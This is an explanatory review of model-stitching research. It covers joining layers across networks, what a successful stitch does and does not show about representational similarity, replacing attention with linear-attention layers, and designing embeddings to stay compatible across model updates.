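Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced model stitching in 2015 to study whether image networks learn equivalent representations. In 2021 Yamini Bansal, Preetum Nakkiran and Boaz Barak stitched together networks with the same architecture but different training, with little loss of accuracy. They took this as support for the idea that all successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations, and argued that stitching would fail between networks with very different representations.

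### A new perception module for an old driving policy

Stitching can also be used to keep a later part of a network working after an update, when that part would take a lot of compute to retrain. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, tried this with a simulated self-driving car. A perception module turns camera images and laser scans into a compact hidden state, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning turns that state into driving commands. The researchers replaced the perception module and froze the policy.

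The driving score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other errors. With the original module, the score was 98.58.

| Change to the perception module | No repair | Linear joining layer | Convolutional joining layer | Policy fine-tuned | Policy retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random start | 34.91 | 96.00 | 98.51 | 96.24 | 99.12 |
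| Different number and placement of cameras | 15.31 | 43.79 | 91.19 | 97.97 | 97.56 |
| Trained on real streets instead of the simulator | 34.76 | 35.63 | 89.88 | 31.35 | 35.10 |

Even a replacement module with the same architecture and training data but a new random initialization ruined the driving when the connection was not repaired. A linear map fixed nearly all of that damage, so the new hidden states contained the information the policy needed, but in different coordinates.

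After the change of cameras, retraining the policy took 22.18 hours and 70,000 steps of driving in the simulator. Training the convolutional layer took 0.91 hours and no driving, and the layer kept 92.5 percent of the original score. The abstract's figure of "over 91%" is for the module trained on real streets, but the times come from the camera change.

Li and colleagues attribute the convolutional layer's advantage to its being more expressive than a linear map. But a 1×1 convolution is itself a linear map at each position, and theirs had only about a thousand weights, with 32 channels in and 32 out. The layers also differed in their inputs and training. The linear layer took whole state vectors and was trained to match 2,048 pairs of old and new states directly. The convolutional layer took feature maps and was trained on labelled data, so that a frozen decoder from the old perception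 system would produce the correct map of the road. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

The labels probably also explain why stitching beat retraining by so much in the last row. The module trained on real streets was poor at interpreting simulated ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, its maps overlapped the true ones by 0.178 with its own decoder and by 0.499 with the convolutional layer and the old decoder. The convolutional layer had therefore adapted the module to the simulator as well as connecting it to the policy. The retrained policy had to learn from the unadapted features. A fairer comparison would have given the perception module the same labelled data before retraining the policy.

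The driving test covered one situation, a right turn at a junction without traffic lights followed by a merge into dense traffic. A high score on this test is good evidence that the connection works, but a manufacturer would need to test many more situations before relying on it.

### Stitching distant layers, unrelated tasks and noise

Stitching can connect layers at very different depths, which suggests that it doesn't succeed only when two representations are alike. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined every block of each of 16 small image networks to every block of the others. A layer from the sending network connected with high accuracy to nearly every layer of the receiving network at the same relative depth or earlier. Late layers could even feed the beginning of another network. Accuracy was generally low when one of the networks was untrained, so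 the joining layers weren't simply solving the task by themselves.

Hernandez and colleagues considered two explanations for why stitching worked. Networks might keep much more detail in their late layers than people assume, or the joining layer might "hack" the receiver by giving it unfamiliar states that still lead to the right answer. They measured how far the stitched states were from the receiver's usual ones. The differences were smaller and less consistent than they would expect from hacking, so they could not confirm that explanation.

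In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) stitched together networks that had learned entirely different things. In one experiment, the sender had seen only patches of plain colour, and the receiver only grey handwritten digits. They assigned each of ten colours to a digit and trained the joining layer so that the stitched network would output the assigned digit. It labelled every colour correctly, whichever layer they joined. By the usual standard, the two networks were fully compatible, despite having learned different things.

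Similar results appeared with larger networks. The receiver's accuracy below is on its own task, and the stitched accuracy is on the sender's inputs.

| Sender | Receiver | Receiver's own accuracy | Stitched accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour patches | Grey digits | 99.0% | 100% |
| Photographs, 10 classes | Recordings of birdsong | 78.0% | 88.4% |
| Random clusters, 1,000 classes | Photographs (ImageNet) | 76.1% | 100% |

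(The last two rows show the result of joining just before the final layer.)

Smith and colleagues made the random clusters without a network, by drawing one random vector for each class and making many copies of it with a little noise added. These clusters failed to stitch at the two earliest points in the ImageNet network, where accuracy was below 5 percent, but from the third block onwards accuracy was at least 96.6 percent.

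Another experiment stitched a digit network to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that the stitched network had to label a 7 as an 8. This worked well in the later layers. The network's states for 7s and 8s must differ for it to distinguish them, yet the joining layer could convert one into the other.

### Why separable clusters are enough

Smith and colleagues think stitching succeeds largely because the sender's hidden states form well-separated clusters, one for each class. That could be enough. In a plane, for example, an affine map can carry the corners of any triangle to the corners of any other, in any order. So if the sender has three tight clusters, and the receiver has three regions that lead to the answers "cat", "dog" and "truck", an affine map can move each cluster into whichever region the labels require, regardless of what the clusters originally represented.

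The same holds for K clusters in a space of at least K − 1 dimensions, unless the cluster centres are arranged in an exceptional way. Ten classes need nine dimensions and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet need 999, while the final hidden layer of the ImageNet network, a ResNet-50, has 2,048. In earlier layers, a 1×1 convolution is more restricted because it must use the same map at every position, which might be why the noise failed there.

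If this explanation is right, blurring the clusters should also make stitching worse. When Smith and colleagues increased the noise around each centre from 0.5 to 1.0, accuracy with a digit network fell as expected, but only from 99.7 to 96.0 percent.

A successful stitch still shows that the sender's states contained the information needed for the stitched task, and that a simple map could put it in a form the receiver could use. The colour can be identified from each colour patch, for example, and the cluster from each noisy vector. Success doesn't show which features of the input carry that information. Suppose an old module recognises cows by their shape and a new one by the grass they stand on. If every cow in the test stands on grass, both modules could connect equally well to the same classifier. The difference would appear only when a cow stood somewhere else, such as on a beach.

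The objection is weaker against the driving study. Choosing one of ten labels requires only ten clusters, but a driving policy has to respond to the positions of other cars and the shape of the road, which arbitrary clusters couldn't represent. The joining layer learned to produce states that let the decoder draw correct maps, and the policy could also use those states, even though it took no part in this training. But the new module might still depend on cues that happen to work in the simulator.

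Failed stitches are also hard to interpret. A network trained on pictures with altered textures reached at most 49.2 percent accuracy when joined to a standard ImageNet network, which scored 76.1 percent by itself. The joining layer may not have trained for long enough, or the network supplying the features may not have separated the classes well.

### Matching the old states directly

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, trace much of the problem to task-loss matching. They stitched each layer of a network to every layer of the same network. Under any sensible measure, a layer should be most similar to itself. They also checked how often each measure identified the corresponding layer of a second network trained from a different random start. They tested a convolutional network (ResNet-18) and a small vision transformer.

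| Measure | Same layer, same network: ResNet | Same layer, same network: transformer | Corresponding layer, other network: ResNet | Corresponding layer, other network: transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, by remaining distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

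Task-loss matching often rated a different layer as more similar to a given layer than that layer was to itself. Training started from the direct-matching solution, which leaves the states unchanged when a layer is joined to itself, but then moved the states away from that solution because doing so improved the output.

Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to distinguish its normal states from unfamiliar ones. In most cases, the detectors separated task-matched states from normal ones almost perfectly. This supports the hacking explanation much more strongly than Hernandez and colleagues' distance measurements did. When direct matching gave high accuracy, however, the detectors classified its states as normal.

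The choice between direct matching and task-loss matching affects any monitor that reads states at the boundary. Direct matching is meant to reproduce the old states, so a frozen probe that reads them has a reasonable chance of still working. Task-loss matching optimizes only the final output, so it can produce states unlike any in the probe's training data. A developer could add a direct-matching term to the task loss, as the driving study's method allows, but would still have to test the probe.

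Balogh and Jelasity accept that failed task-loss matching can be evidence that two representations are not functionally similar, because a stricter method is unlikely to connect them if training on the final output can't. Smith and colleagues are more doubtful, since training may not have found the best joining layer. Both groups worked mainly with image classifiers, so it is unclear how much of this applies to language models.

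### Testing what each model ignores

Direct matching doesn't solve the problem of different cues. If two networks both put cats in one cluster and dogs in another, a map between the clusters will fit well even when one network looks at ears and the other at a coloured pixel in the corner. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, found that direct matching was fooled in just this way. Their solution is to test what each network ignores as well as what it responds to:

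1. Take a training image and record the sender's hidden state at the point where the networks will be joined.
2. Start from random noise and adjust its pixels until the sender's state is almost the same as for the original image. To the sender, the two inputs are now nearly indistinguishable.
3. Run the adjusted noise through the receiver on its own, and train the joining layer so that the stitched network reproduces the receiver's response.
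4. Test the stitched network on ordinary images.

If the receiver ignores the same image features as the sender, it responds to the adjusted noise as it does to the original image, and the joining layer learns a map that also works on ordinary images. If the sender recognises cats only by a coloured pixel, the noise needs only that pixel to produce the sender's response to a cat. The receiver doesn't recognise this noise as a cat, so the joining layer learns the wrong responses and fails the test.

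In one experiment, researchers joined several sender networks to one receiver trained on CIFAR-10. One sender had learned from images containing a pixel whose colour indicated the class. With ordinary stitching at the deeper layers, this sender appeared highly similar to the receiver, whether training used direct matching or the receiver's outputs. With the new method, its similarity quickly fell to chance at deeper joins. Similarity fell much less for networks that differed only in their random initialisation.

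The method also reduced a second kind of error, in which the joining layer learns a cue that neither network had learned. When Athanasiadis and colleagues added telltale pixels only to the images used for stitching, ordinary joining layers relied on them. With the new method, this effect was often close to zero.

The test does not work if training uses only the correct labels, because the adjusted noise keeps the original image's label and training never uses the receiver's own response to it. The method needs the receiver's complete old network, which a developer who has just replaced a module would normally still have. It also needs the new module's gradients to adjust the noise. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and acknowledge that they have no independent standard of functional similarity to check their results against.

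### Replacing attention layers

Language-model developers have a strong incentive to replace attention, the part of a transformer that lets each token use information from earlier ones. For each new token, attention compares a query vector with a stored key for every earlier token and takes a weighted average of their stored values. The number of stored keys and values grows with the length of the text, so long texts require a lot of memory and computation.

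Linear-attention and state-space layers keep a memory of fixed size instead. One common design, Gated DeltaNet, stores a matrix S for each attention head and updates it at every token:

S_new = e^g (S − βSkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ

Here k and v are the token's key and value. The number g is negative and makes old content fade, while β controls how strongly the layer erases what it had stored under k and writes v in its place. Multiplying S by the query gives the output, which has the same width as the old attention layer's output, so one can compare the two directly. But the matrix S has no counterpart in the old layer, and the new layer has no table of attention weights, so one can't check a finding such as "this head attends to the previous mention of a name" in the same way after the swap.

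Converting an attention model usually begins with training each replacement to reproduce the output of the layer it will replace. *RADLADS* (2025) trains the replacement beside the original attention layer, then removes the original. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) also matches outputs, using squared error. It then inserts each replacement into the model separately, measures how much recall drops, and keeps attention in the quarter of layers where the drop is largest. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) keeps individual attention heads instead of whole layers, often only 10 to 20, and rescales their outputs to match the new components around them.

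*Taylor-Calibrate* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that matching layers one by one guarantees little about the whole model. The method first sets each new layer's memory according to how far back the old layer attended. If a head attended 100 tokens back on average, its replacement's memory starts with a half-life of 100 tokens, so it keeps about 99.3 percent of its content at each step. The method then briefly trains each new layer to match the old layer's output. In one version of Qwen2.5-3B, copying the old weights alone gave a perplexity of 37,337. Matching the outputs reduced it to 2,016, and setting the memory first reduced it to 424. The model was still nearly useless, with an average score of 32.1 on short tests, compared with 30.9 for the version with copied weights.

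Part of the problem is that each replacement learns from the original model's hidden states, but in the finished model its input comes from other replacements, each slightly wrong. As a rough illustration, suppose 27 layers each add an error equal to 5 percent of the hidden state's length. The total error is about 26 percent of that length if the errors point in unrelated directions, and 135 percent if they all point the same way.

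How much attention remains therefore makes a large difference. These are Zhou and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B after layer-by-layer matching, before any training of the whole model:

| Attention layers kept | Short tests | Finding information in long texts |
|---|---|---|
| All (original model) | 70.7 | 94.0 |
| 75% | 65.5 | 65.1 |
| 50% | 49.0 | 0.7 |
| 25% | 35.6 | 0.1 |

Training the whole model repairs much of the damage, but unevenly. After 700 million tokens, a converted Llama-3.2-3B scored 64.8 on the short tests, almost matching the original's 65.6, but 63.4 on long texts, where the original scored 89.6. A 1.5-billion-parameter model regained roughly its original long-text performance after much longer training. Testing only on short questions can therefore make a replacement look complete while the model still performs worse on long texts.

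*On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) replaces 27 of 36 attention layers and matches their states separately. It then trains all the model's weights to reproduce the original's output probabilities, first on fixed text and later on text the new model writes itself. This output objective does not require the hidden states to stay the same, even in the layers that kept their attention. A probe anywhere in the model could therefore stop working, so the developer should test them all.

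Some layers are much easier to replace than others. Ren, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *From Sparsity to Simplicity*, replaced attention in image transformers with either Mamba, a state-space layer, or an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent layer. They trained only the new layers. These are the accuracies for the largest model, which scored 81.8 percent before the change:

| Layers replaced | Mamba | LSTM |
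|---|---|---|
| First three | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Fourth to sixth | 81.0% | 74.1% |
| Seventh to ninth | 81.1% | 74.9% |
| Last three | 81.8% | 76.2% |
| All twelve | 79.7% | 73.8% |

Ren and colleagues suggest that the last layers are easiest to replace because their attention concentrates on a few parts of the image. It could also help that errors there pass through fewer later layers. In either case, equal accuracy shows only that the classifier received enough information to name the object. As the clustered noise showed, a connection at the last layers can work with less resemblance to the original states than a connection elsewhere in the network.

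### Designing for compatibility in advance

All these methods repair a connection after an update, but image-search services have a reason to prevent the break. They store a vector for every picture and compare each new query with these vectors. If an update changes the coordinates, the service has to process the whole collection again, which is expensive and may be impossible if it no longer has the original pictures.

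Backward-compatible training, an early solution, keeps the old model's classifier and penalises the new model when that classifier does badly on the new model's vectors. This makes reader stability part of the training objective. The formal goal is that replacing one of two old vectors with the new model's vector for the same picture should not move pictures of the same class further apart or pictures of different classes closer together.

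In *A Stationary (and Therefore Compatible) Representation is All You Need*, Biondi, Pernici and colleagues (2026) fix the coordinates before training begins. They assign each class to a corner of a regular simplex, a shape whose corners are all equally far apart. In two dimensions it is an equilateral triangle, and in d dimensions it has d + 1 corners. Unused corners are reserved for future classes. The corners never move, so every version of the model learns to place pictures near the same ones.

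They prove that this satisfies both conditions on average, provided that each update makes the classes more compact. Suppose each class's vectors are spread evenly around its corner. If old vectors have an average cosine of 0.8 with their corner, two old vectors of the same class have an average cosine of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other. If the update raises the average cosine with the corner to 0.9, an old vector and a new one of the same class have an average cosine of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so they are closer together than two old ones. Vectors of different classes move further apart because the cosine between any two corners is negative. In two dimensions it is −0.5, so the average cosine between vectors of different classes falls from 0.64 × −0.5 = −0.32 to 0.72 × −0.5 = −0.36.

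Individual pictures can still violate the conditions. The proof also assumes that the network can place each picture's vector freely, and an update that made a class more spread out would break the compactness assumption. Ordinary training fixes only the average position of each class, so Biondi and colleagues add a second objective that keeps each picture's new vector close to its own old one and away from the old vectors of other pictures. They report that a search service can then use updated models, and occasionally a better replacement model, without reprocessing its collection.

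A frozen probe for one of the fixed classes should also benefit, because the direction it depends on doesn't change. The fixed corners don't protect a probe for something the classes don't describe, such as the lighting in a picture. To protect such a probe, a developer would have to include that property in the training objective or test the probe after each update.
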